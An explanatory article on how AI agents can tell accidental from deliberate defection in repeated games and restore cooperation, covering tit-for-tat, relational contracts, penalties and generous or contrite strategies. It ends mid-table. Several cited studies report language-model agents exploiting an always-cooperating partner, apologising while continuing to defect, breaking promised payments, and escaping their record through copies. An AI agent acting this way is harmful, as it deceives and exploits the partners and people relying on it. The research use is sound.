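# Repair protocols for AI agents: telling honest error from exploitation and restoring cooperation

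## Why one accidental defection can end cooperation

A repair protocol is a set of rules that two parties follow when one of them breaks a cooperative arrangement. The rules cover how the parties judge the breach, how the offender explains it and makes amends, how they check the explanation, and whether they go on working together. People have such rules, mostly unwritten, in trade, diplomacy and friendship. AI agents (programs, now usually built on large language models, that act on someone's behalf) need them too, because they increasingly deal with one another over many rounds. Sooner or later one agent will break the arrangement by accident, and its partner will see the breach but not the reason for it.

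### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* describes these values as the most common in the literature. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

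Repetition changes the calculation by an amount that depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. δ can also stand for the chance that another round will follow, as in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ = 0.9. A player who defects on a cooperator in the first round gains 2 points. If the partner then never cooperates again, the defector gives up 2 points in each remaining round, or 18 points over the nine rounds expected on average.

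So cooperation can benefit both players, provided that each answers defection in some way. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, against 14 entries in the first and 63 in the second, even though the second group of entrants knew the earlier result and had tried to design something better (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007, *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*). But no program in those tournaments made a mistake.

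### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Noise is the probability that an intended action is carried out or observed wrongly. Suppose agents A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | A | B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects (slip) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
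| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They swap moves in round 5 and in every round after that until another error occurs. Each now averages 2.5 points a round. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) describe the same cycle starting without any defection, when A cooperates and B misreads the move as a defection.

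If a second slip makes the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperate instead, both cooperate and the echo stops. If it makes the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defect, both defect, and each keeps copying the other's defection until a third slip. Without errors, tit-for-tat only swaps the two players' last moves, and errors are as likely to move the pair into any of the four possible outcomes as out of it. Over a long enough game, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its rounds in each outcome. Each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both tossed coins and a quarter less than the 3 points from uninterrupted cooperation. Imhof and colleagues derive the formula for any payoffs.

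That result does not depend on the noise level. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, credit Molander with showing in 1985 that tit-for-tat collapses under arbitrarily small error rates. A low error rate only delays the first slip. If each agent slips in 1% of rounds, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. Roughly four in five pairs that meet for only ten rounds will have no slips, but a pair of programs that trade messages all day will have many.

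A slip also leaves the two sides with different accounts of what happened. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) analyses a version of the game in which neither player can tell whether the other's move was executed correctly, and a player whose own move went wrong does not know it either. In the table above, A may believe that it cooperated in round 3, in which case B's retaliation in round 4 looks unprovoked to A. Strategies that forgive some defections can stop the cycle of retaliation, but they leave a player somewhat exposed to a partner who defects on purpose.

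Language models do not necessarily play tit-for-tat, and their reactions to a single defection have varied. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. An agent was more forgiving in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), where each player chose a quantity, and a higher quantity meant taking more at the partner's expense. When the experimenters raised one player's quantity to 5.625, the other retaliated with 5.0. When they then cut the first player's quantity to 2.5, a conciliatory move, the other returned to 3.75. This single controlled demonstration provides little evidence of how often agents recover.

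In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a survival game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks a game when it had no memory of earlier games and 1.3 when it remembered a teammate who had always been right. When the teammate had failed in the first game only, Opus made 2.1 checks a game over the ten faultless games that followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2.6, 0.6 and 2.8 checks in the same three conditions, so after one early mistake, the teammate's clean record did not reduce Gemini's checking below the no-memory level.

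Agents that try to judge whether a partner defected on purpose can still get stuck retaliating against each other. Mahadew and Shock built agents that estimate a partner's intention from its noisy actions. The estimates helped against a fixed tit-for-tat player. But when two of the intention-estimating agents played each other, mutual cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds as noise rose from 10% to 15%, because each agent took the other's mistaken retaliation as evidence of hostility.

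### Honest error and exploitation

Here, a defection is any action that breaks the cooperative arrangement, whatever its cause. An honest error is a defection that the agent did not intend. Honest errors can happen in four ways, most of which occur in current AI agents.

The simplest kind of accidental defection is an error in execution. The simulations in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the software records a defection if it cannot read a valid move in a model's reply after one retry. If an agent meant to cooperate but garbled its answer, it gets 5 points and a cooperating partner gets 0 instead of 3. The list of moves does not show whether the defection was deliberate.

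An agent can also misread its partner's moves. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model sentence by sentence as it played. In one game, its partner had cooperated in every round, but the model at first read the history as showing cooperation in most rounds but not all, and corrected itself only after rereading. Against tit-for-tat, the model misjudged its partner's strategy. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly took its partner for one that always defects, so it kept defecting against a player that would have returned to cooperation as soon as the model did.

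Agents may also misunderstand the terms. The experiments in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed the usual penalties, so that each player got three years in prison if both cooperated and only one if both defected. Mistral-Nemo, a small model, still cooperated in every opening round when it answered without a reasoning step. GPT-4o defected in 70% of opening rounds without reasoning and in 35% with it. Both models are old now, but any agent that recognises a familiar kind of deal may act on the familiar terms instead of the ones it was given.

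The remaining cause is inability to perform. An agent may promise a partner a dataset by noon, then find at eleven that its access to the server has expired. It will break the agreement even if it understood the terms and intended to keep them.

Exploitation is a defection chosen because it benefits the defector at the partner's expense. Das and Dube recorded a clear case with the same reasoning model. With a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, switched to defection in the eighth and defected for the remaining 23. In one of these games, once the model had concluded that its partner would cooperate regardless, it switched to defection after as few as five more sentences of reasoning.

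Different causes of defection need different remedies. A garbled reply calls for better software and an ambiguous term for clearer wording, and punishment deters neither. Exploitation stops only when the exploiter no longer gains from it. But the first time a defection occurs, all five causes can look the same in the record, as a single defection after a run of cooperation.

### Agreements that no court enforces

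Two agents who keep cooperating in the repeated game have a relational contract, an agreement they keep because the future relationship is worth more to them than breaking it. The idea began in sociology and law. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) drew attention to how business dealings depend on trust, and the American law professor Ian Macneil developed the concept of relational contracting in a 1974 article. *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract* (Kay) explains the central idea, that what a contract means often depends on the social setting in which people make it and carry it out. For example, a factory and its supplier of twenty years will both know how late a delivery can acceptably be, even if it isn't written down.

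Economists gave the notion a narrower, more exact definition. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as "informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships". Such an agreement enforces itself only as long as neither side has to give up more to keep the relationship going than the relationship can still bring in. These agreements are also hard to build. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) suggests that they underlie many of the management practices that give firms a lasting advantage, which may help explain why competitors who understand the practices still fail to adopt them.

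A's slip in round 3 changes B's estimate of how A will behave, and B's retaliation then changes A's estimate of B. Future rounds are still worth as much as before, and both agents would gain by going back to 3 points a round, so repair has to change the agents' estimates of each other.

### The Prussian artillery

A well-known example of this sort of repair comes from the trenches of the First World War. On quiet sectors of the Western Front, small units faced each other for long periods and often avoided harming each other. Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, treats this "live and let live" system as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which soldiers cooperated by shooting to miss. They enforced the system by showing that they could retaliate and by punishing breaches. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show that they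 could hit enemy soldiers if they wished, and soldiers commonly answered a serious breach with two or three shots for each one fired at them.

A British officer recalled having tea with a company opposite a Saxon unit when he heard shouting and went out to look. Men of both armies were standing on their parapets. A salvo of shells landed, hurting no one, and everybody took cover while the British swore at the Germans. Then a German climbed back onto his parapet and called out that they were very sorry and hoped no one was hurt. "It is not our fault," he shouted, "it is that damned Prussian artillery."

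The British had reason to believe the apology. Au and Nau (2006) note in *Accident or Intention* that it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour, which had given the British ample evidence that these men wanted quiet as much as they did. Blaming the artillery was also plausible, because gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than infantrymen and so had less stake in the truce. For the same reason, infantry on both sides made an effort to stay on good terms with their own artillery observers. The speaker also stood up in full view of angry armed men, a risk that someone planning an attack would have had little reason to take.

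The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It is one officer's recollection, and the passage Axelrod quotes ends with the apology. Au and Nau interpret the apology as having prevented retaliation. Gelman's *Methodology as ideology* also objects that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, since holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. If Gelman is right, the Saxon's excuse was easier to believe than most, because his unit had nothing to gain from the salvo. An agent that has just earned 5 points from its "accident" has a less believable excuse.

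The truces broke down after headquarters began to order raids on enemy trenches, which, unlike rifle fire, it could monitor through prisoners and casualties. After a raid, according to Axelrod, the side attacked did not know whether to expect another, and the raiders knew that retaliation would come but not when or where. A battalion could no longer promise restraint because it no longer decided whether to raid, and each retaliation provoked another.

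### The steps of repair

The Saxon soldier improvised an explanation, and his listeners had no means of checking it beyond what they already knew of his unit. A designed protocol can do more, in roughly this order:

1. Agree terms. Before anything goes wrong, the agents settle what counts as a defection, what remedy follows, and when they may renegotiate, that is, change the terms or penalties later.
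2. Respond. The injured agent has to choose its next action before it knows the cause, because the next round will not wait for an inquiry.
3. Judge. It then estimates from the record how likely it is that the defection was deliberate.
4. Explain and pay. The offender admits the defection and accounts for it. Words alone are cheap, and Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, observed language-model agents that apologised and went on defecting. The protocol may therefore demand a costly apology, which comes with a sacrifice, or compensation, a transfer to the injured agent.
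5. Verify. An audit, a costly check of whether the claimed error really was one, guards against false claims of error.
6. Resume or end. The agents return to cooperation at once, in stages, or after a penance, a period in which the offender cooperates while the injured agent does not. Otherwise they part.

### What is different about software agents

Most of the theory behind these steps is about people and firms. Software agents differ in some ways that help an honest agent prove its case, and in one way that helps a dishonest agent escape.

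AI agents can keep records that no human partner could supply, including the reasoning that came before a move. These records are incomplete, though. Das and Dube found that ideas such as exploitation could be present in the model's internal activity long before they appeared in its written reasoning, or without ever being written down. Investigators can also rerun an agent with part of its memory removed, which they cannot do with a person. Chen compared each model with a version that carried no memory between games, to separate its response to a teammate's history from its ordinary caution.

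However, copies and new identities are easy to create. The 2005 prisoner's dilemma competition allowed each participant to enter up to 20 programs, and some entered teams in which 19 "slaves" gave away points to one "master". Such masters took the top two places among 165 entries in the noisy category. Au and Nau concluded that their own program, which came third, would have won if the rules had limited such teams to ten members. An agent that can return under a new name, or have many copies vouch for it, can escape its record of defections.

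## Agreeing remedies and renegotiation terms in advance

The first step of repair is to agree on terms before any defection, when neither agent knows which of them will need forgiving. Leaving the terms open can be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification. The system had no stopping condition or budget, so the loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.

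Ye and Tan propose a contract that specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and termination conditions. Each contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. These states separate some causes of failure, since a contract expires when the agent runs out of time but is violated when the agent exceeds its resource limits. But accidental and deliberate overruns both count as violations, so the parties still need a remedy that works for both.

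### How large a promise the future can back

Suppose the terms oblige agent A to pay agent B an amount P after a defection. If no court will collect the money, A pays only if paying leaves it better off than walking away. Let v be what A earns per round while the relationship lasts, and u its outside option, meaning what it would earn per round without the relationship. Paying costs A the amount P now and preserves a gain of v − u in every later round. The weights of those rounds, δ + δ² + …, add up to δ/(1 − δ). A's promise is therefore credible only if

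P ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (v − u).

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studied how the self-enforcement condition limits the pay that one party can promise another, and showed that the best contracts can often use the same terms in every period.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A gets 2 more points a round from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, so with δ = 0.9 the most A would give up to keep its partner is 9 × 2 = 18 points. B loses 3 points when A slips, and A can easily promise to make up that loss. At δ = 0.6, A's limit falls to exactly 3 points. If δ is lower still, so that fewer than 2.5 rounds are expected including the current one, A would rather lose its partner than make up the loss.

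The availability of other partners matters as much as patience. If A could earn 2.8 points a round with somebody else, the relationship with B would be worth only 0.2 points a round to A, and the limit would be 1.8 even at δ = 0.9. A marketplace that makes switching partners easy therefore makes promises of compensation less believable.

The agents can raise the limit on what one of them can credibly promise by lowering the other's, but they cannot raise the total. At δ = 0.9, each can credibly promise 18 points, for a total of 36. If B transfers one point to A every round as part of the ordinary terms, A has more to lose, so its limit rises to 27 while B's drops to 9. That may be sensible if A is more likely to make mistakes that cause large losses.

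All this assumes that each side knows what the other could earn elsewhere. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses a principal (the party who pays for work) whose alternatives are known only to her. If she has the bargaining power, she gains by understating her alternatives to make large promised payments look credible, then refusing to pay. If the other side has it, she gains by overstating them to get better terms. An agent's own account of how much it values a relationship is thus poor evidence of what it will give up to save it.

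Operators typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, and Ye and Tan conclude that sanctions on the agent itself do not work. Such an agent has no later rounds to lose, so its δ is close to 0, and so is the largest payment it can credibly promise. The operator usually has a longer future, so a promise of compensation is more credible if it binds an account the operator will keep using after the agent is gone.

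### Promises that software carries out

Software can also make the transfer itself, so that it no longer depends on A's willingness. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared the two arrangements in a board game called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue square. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all red for one player and all blue for the other. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. On some boards, neither player can finish without two chips from the other.

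In the version without contracts, a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. Across six models, agents broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. The figures include cases in which the agent had run out of chips, so they don't separate exploitation from inability to pay.

In the enforced version, the agents negotiated beforehand which squares each would pay for. A separate judge model turned their agreement into a structured record, and the game moved the chips automatically. The pair's joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games, up from 61%. Where only one player needed help, the contract raised that player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's reward.

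Enforcement alone did not produce these gains. Wyse and colleagues also tried a version in which the contract was the agents' negotiation in ordinary language, and the judge reread it every turn to decide whether it covered a move. On boards where the agents depended on each other, both then finished only 46% of the time, which is worse than with no contract. They had agreed to cover about as many squares as in the structured version, roughly 2.6 a game. Finishing took four chips between them, so they still needed more deals, but they proposed only 1.4 a game, compared with 3.0 under structured contracts. When they turned a deal down, they cited their existing contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under structured contracts. Many seem to have believed that the contract covered more than it did.

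Under the structured contract, a player who could not supply a promised chip also immediately scored zero for the game. This severe penalty deters cheating, but it is the same for an agent that miscounted its chips as for one that spent them on purpose. The models are also old now, each played only against a copy of itself, and no pair played a second game in which it could repair any damage from the first.

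### Ending the relationship, damages and fees

Agents that want a milder penalty can choose between several remedies. The table compares them in the running example with δ = 0.9, assuming that A defects once and the agents otherwise cooperate for as long as the remedy allows. It gives each agent's expected total payoff from the round of the defection onwards.

| Remedy | A (offender) | B (injured) |
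|---|---|---|
| No defection, for comparison | 30 | 30 |
| The relationship ends and both defect | 14 | 9 |
| A pays damages of 3 | 29 | 30 |
| A pays an agreed fee of 2.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

A gets fewer than 30 points in every case, so each remedy deters a deliberate defection. After an honest error, ending the relationship destroys 37 of the 60 points the pair could have expected, while with either payment the pair loses only the one point wasted by the defection. Ending the relationship does more damage the longer it would have lasted. If each agent slips in 1% of rounds and any slip ends the relationship, a pair that could have expected 100 rounds together can expect only about 34.

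Damages equal to B's loss put B where it would have been if A had cooperated. They do not depend on A's intention, so nobody has to establish it. They also let A break the arrangement when A would gain more than B would lose. For example, an agent offered 10 points for the use of its time can accept, pay B 3 points and leave nobody worse off. However, if B notices only half of A's defections, A expects to pay 1.5 points for each defection that gains it 2, so it still benefits from defecting. Damages of 3 points deter A only if B detects more than two thirds of defections. B's loss may also be hard to measure. In a game the loss is known to be 3 points, but only B may know how much a late dataset harmed it, and B gains by exaggerating.

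Agreeing on a fee in advance avoids an argument about how much B lost, but the agents must choose the amount carefully. With a fee of 1, A could defect on B in every round and keep 4 points each time, more than it gets from cooperating. In this example, any fee above 2 makes defecting worse for A than cooperating, and a fee of 3 also fully compensates B.

### Paying to withdraw

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, developed a theory of withdrawal fees for automated agents. Under a levelled commitment contract, either side may withdraw at any time by paying the other a penalty they agreed at the start, and a higher penalty makes the contract more binding.

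The alternative to a withdrawal fee is a contingency contract, which lists possible future events and what the parties must do in each. Sandholm and Lesser doubt that automated agents can use such contracts well. The people behind an agent often cannot foresee every event, and the list becomes unmanageable once combinations of events matter. Some events are also visible to only one side, which can lie about them. With a withdrawal fee, the parties don't have to list events in advance or verify that they happened. The agent that loses its server access just before its dataset is due can pay the fee and leave, and its partner need not find out whether it really lost access.

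Their main example has a contractor who wants a task done and a contractee who can do it. Each may later receive a better offer from someone else. The contractor's alternative will cost between 0 and 100, and the contractee's will pay between 0 and 110, with all prices in each range equally likely. On average, the contractor could get the task done elsewhere for 50 and the contractee could earn 55 elsewhere, so no binding price suits both. If they instead agree on a price of 52.5, with a penalty of 26.25 if the contractor withdraws and 30 if the contractee does, the contractor's expected cost falls from 50 to 44.94 and the contractee's expected income rises from 55 to 59.81. Both gain because each can leave when an unusually good offer arrives.

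Both agents would gain still more if each withdrew whenever an outside offer beat the contract even after it paid the penalty. For the contractor, that means any offer below 52.5 − 26.25 = 26.25, and for the contractee, any offer above 52.5 + 30 = 82.5. But when one agent withdraws first, the other is released without paying a penalty and collects its partner's, so each has a reason to wait for the other to withdraw.

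To calculate the size of this effect, suppose that both parties must decide at the same moment and that both pay if both withdraw. A contractor who withdraws always pays 26.25, but withdrawing helps only if the contractee would have stayed, since otherwise the contractor would have been free anyway. If the contractee stays with probability s, withdrawing is worthwhile only when the outside offer saves the contractor more than 26.25/s. In equilibrium s is about 0.82, which raises the required saving to 32, so the contractor withdraws only for an offer below 20.50. By the same reasoning, the contractee withdraws only for an offer above 90.24.

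Some contracts stay in force even though both sides would be better off without them. If the contractor can get the task done elsewhere for 23 and the contractee has an offer of 85, both would profit from withdrawing even after paying their penalties, but neither does. Their contract only transfers 52.5 from one to the other, so by staying in it they together give up 85 − 23 = 62.

Sandholm and Lesser suggest making one side declare first. The second side then has no reason to bluff. It stays if the first has withdrawn, and otherwise withdraws only if it would gain by doing so. The first side may still stay in the hope that the second will withdraw, but the game now has only one equilibrium. If no trusted intermediary can enforce the order, each side will try to declare last, so Sandholm and Lesser propose that both send encrypted decisions and release the keys only once both messages have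 arrived. They also recommend penalties that rise over time, which stops agents from endlessly leaving contracts and signing new ones. Mitsubishi used levelled commitment in an electronic market for construction waste in Japan.

A withdrawal fee helps repair by turning one common kind of defection, inability to perform, into a permitted move with a known price. It does not help an agent that garbles its reply or misreads its partner, because that agent does not know it has anything to withdraw from. Agents therefore also need a damages clause. Unless software collects the penalty, the penalty must stay within the limit set by the self-enforcement condition.

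### Threats that both sides would rather cancel

The agents may also want to change their terms along the way. If the dataset will be three hours late but its recipient does not need it until evening, a rule against moving the deadline would turn a harmless delay into a breach. Informal understandings can supply some of this flexibility. In experiments with people, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that such understandings eased the trade-off between rigid and flexible contracts but did not remove it.

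The freedom to renegotiate can also undo a penalty. Suppose A and B agree that any defection will end cooperation for good, and A defects. If they carry out the threat, each will earn 2 points less in every later round than if they cooperated. A proposes that they resume cooperating, and B does better in the remaining rounds by agreeing. If A foresaw this, the threat did not deter it from defecting.

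Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection precise. They start from agreements that neither player would want to break alone, whatever has happened so far. Such an agreement prescribes a continuation for each history, for example cooperation after a clean record and mutual defection after a breach. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation is better for both players than another. The threat to defect forever fails this test because both players prefer the cooperation that follows a clean record.

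They also proved which agreements pass when players are patient enough. For each possible offender, there must be a punishment that gives the offender less than the agreement did, even if it resists, and gives the injured player at least as much as before. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in one step of the proof and showed that the result still holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, penance meets both conditions, because the injured player earns more during it than from ordinary cooperation.

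Some games offer no such punishment. Farrell and Maskin give a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Two players could take turns winning and average 1/2 each, instead of the 1/3 they get from playing at random. But whatever the punisher plays, the offender has a response that earns at least as much as the punisher gets. No punishment therefore hurts only the offender, and the players fall back on random play. Such games are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game with finitely many moves has an efficient agreement that passes the test, again for patient players.

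Unequal agreements are harder to sustain. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that jointly restrict output, the firms can sustain the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. When the firms compete on price, each needs nearly a third. A player with a very small share has little to lose, so it is hard to find a punishment that leaves that player worse off and still satisfies the partner.

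Compensation is more likely to survive renegotiation than a threat of mutual harm. If A owes B 3 points, B loses 3 points by waiving the debt, so A and B would not both prefer to cancel it. B's threat to leave is also credible if B has another partner who is just as good. Better alternatives make that threat more credible, but they also make B's own promises to pay less credible.

It also matters when the parties can renegotiate. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) studies repeated games with payments between the players. It points out that earlier authors made different and often unstated assumptions about whether players can renegotiate before a payment falls due, before they act, or both. The next experiment shows how much this timing can matter.

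### Renegotiation after the money is spent

A supplier that adapts a product to one customer spends money it cannot recover. If the two settle the price afterwards, the customer can offer almost nothing, and the supplier will accept because the adapted product is useless to anyone else. A supplier that expects this does not adapt the product. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Yao, Yang and colleagues tested whether contracts solve the hold-up problem for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, October 2026). In their game, adapting a unit costs the seller $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it. The agents played 1,440 games in 96 business settings, under five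 sets of rules. Four of the sets came from an experiment with 960 people (Hoppe and Schmitz, *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, 2011). The table gives the share of pairs in which the seller adapted the unit.

| Rules after the seller has decided whether to adapt | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract: the buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price: the same, but the rules mention 15 as a usual, non-binding price | not tested | 0% |
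| Fixed price: the sale takes place at 15 automatically | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option: the buyer may buy at 15, otherwise there is no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option: the buyer may buy at 15 or offer its own price instead | 67.2% | 0% |

The plain option works because a buyer will pay 15 for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10. The seller therefore has to adapt to make the sale, and earns 15 − 8 = 7. If the buyer can let the option lapse and name its own price, it has no reason to pay 15. One Opus seller gave this reason for refusing to adapt: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

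The sellers judged the buyers correctly. When Yao and colleagues separately told buyers that the seller had already adapted the unit, no buyer offered more than 1. Sellers who were not told to maximise profit still adapted in every game with the plain option and in none with the renegotiable one. In 48 games with new numbers, the option price was so low that the buyer would take even an unadapted unit. Adapting would only have cost the seller money, and no seller adapted, so the agents were not simply following a rule that options protect investment.

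People behave differently. Concern for the other party's payoff does not explain why, since the buyer is equally free to set the price with a renegotiable option and with no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract acts as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, likewise found that an initial contract strongly affects how people renegotiate. The agents showed no sign of this effect, even when the rules named 15 as the usual price. A flexible contract that a designer copies from human business practice may work only because of how people feel about contracts.

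Yao and colleagues conclude that a firm whose agent has to invest first should use an option that rules out renegotiation, if the parties can commit to that. Committing is hard because if a buyer lets such an option lapse on an adapted unit, both sides would gain from a sale at any price between 0 and 22, so both would want to drop the ban on further offers. The ban held in the experiment because the rules allowed no further move. Two agents that can rewrite their own contract would need an outside party, or software that neither controls, to enforce it. They can still leave some terms open, such as prices and deadlines for work that neither side has begun, while fixing the payment for anything on which one side has already spent money.

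The agents also knew that they would never meet again after a single game. That amounts to a discount factor of 0, at which the self-enforcement condition rules out any voluntary payment. The theory of relational contracts therefore predicts the 0% result, which provides no evidence of what the same agents would do if they expected to meet again.

The condition does show when repetition could help. A buyer who never gets adapted units can still buy ordinary ones for almost nothing and earn about 10 a round. If it agrees to pay 10 for each adapted unit, it earns 12, so the relationship is worth 2 a round to it. Refusing to pay would save it 10 once. It keeps paying only if 10 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 2, which requires δ to be at least 5/6, or about six expected rounds. The seller must also stop adapting after a refusal. At a price of 15, the buyer would earn only 7 a round, less than without the relationship,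 so no discount factor would be high enough.

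## Choosing how to respond to a single unexplained defection

Even with agreed terms, B has to make its next move after A defects, before any payment arrives. If the agents also cannot exchange messages and B cannot check what went wrong, B needs a fixed rule for choosing that move based on the moves so far. A needs one too, because the cycle of retaliation depends on how both agents respond.

The rule has to stop retaliation soon after an accident without making deliberate defection profitable. The table compares five rules in the running example. The third column shows how many points two agents using the same rule lose in total after one slip. Together they earn 6 points in a round of mutual cooperation, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. The last column shows the long-run average score per round of a partner that always defects, which should be below the 3 points it would get by cooperating.

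| Rule | How it works | Pair's loss from one slip | Permanent defector's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the partner's last move | 1 point a round until another error | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but answer a third of defections with cooperation | 3 points on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but accept retaliation for one's own defection | 2 points | 1 |
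| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, otherwise change it | 5 points | 3 |
| Forgiver | Answer a defection with one defection, then cooperate whatever the partner did | 1 point a round until another error | 3 |

### How much generosity is safe

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that some unconditional generosity can repair tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation. Under the resulting rule, generous tit-for-tat, a player always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after the partner defects. If A defects by mistake in round 3, B cooperates in round 4 with probability g, and mutual cooperation resumes. Otherwise B defects, and A faces the same choice in round 5. With g = 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliatory defections on average.

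A higher g ends retaliation sooner but reduces the penalty for defecting. The highest safe value follows from the payoffs, which are T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Because the generous player's next move depends only on its partner's last move, a very patient partner has only two patterns of exploitation to consider.

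It can defect in every round. It then earns T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise, so defection does not pay if

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

Or it can defect in every other round. It earns T when it defects. In the next round it cooperates, and earns R if the generous player has forgiven it and S if not. This is no better than two rounds of mutual cooperation if

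T + gR + (1 − g)S ≤ 2R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

Both conditions must hold, so the highest safe rate is min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}, which is one third here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits this formula to Molander but gives the rate for these payoffs as 25%, which is an arithmetic error.

Forgiving one third of defections is still too generous for agents that discount the future. A single defection gains 2 points now and loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − g, so it is unprofitable only if g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). The limit is 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, when the agents expect three rounds in all. Noise also lowers the limit, because retaliation then depends less on what the partner chose. If 5% of moves go wrong, the limit at δ = 0.9 is about 21%.

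If two agents each slip in 1% of rounds and forgive 26% of defections, they average 2.96 points a round, compared with 2.25 if they play tit-for-tat. Agents have to choose at random which defections to forgive. If an agent forgave every fourth defection, a partner that kept count could defect without retaliation each time forgiveness was due.

A safe forgiveness rate ensures only that a permanent defector would have earned more by cooperating. The generous player can still lose out. If it forgives a third of the defections, it earns 0.67 points a round, when it could earn 1 by always defecting.

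### Contrition, and what it needs to work

Generosity changes how the injured agent responds, but the offender can also help by not retaliating against a punishment it provoked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sugden's work on players who know when they have made an error, although their partners do not, and who atone by cooperating more afterwards.

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks each player's standing. Both start in good standing. A player loses it by defecting on a partner in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. A player using this strategy defects only when they are in good standing and their partner is not.

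If A defects by mistake in round 3, it loses its standing. In round 4, B defects and A cooperates. That restores A's standing, and B keeps its own because its defection was justified, so both cooperate from round 5. Accepting the punishment is in A's interest, because defecting again in round 4 would gain it 1 point but delay the punishment to round 5, when it could have been earning 3. A permanent defector never regains its standing and earns 1 point a round after the first, as it would against ordinary tit-for-tat.

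All this assumes the agents agree on what each of them did. Suppose nobody defects by mistake in round 3, but B misreads A's cooperation as a defection.

| Round | A | B | How the defector sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates, but sees A defect | |
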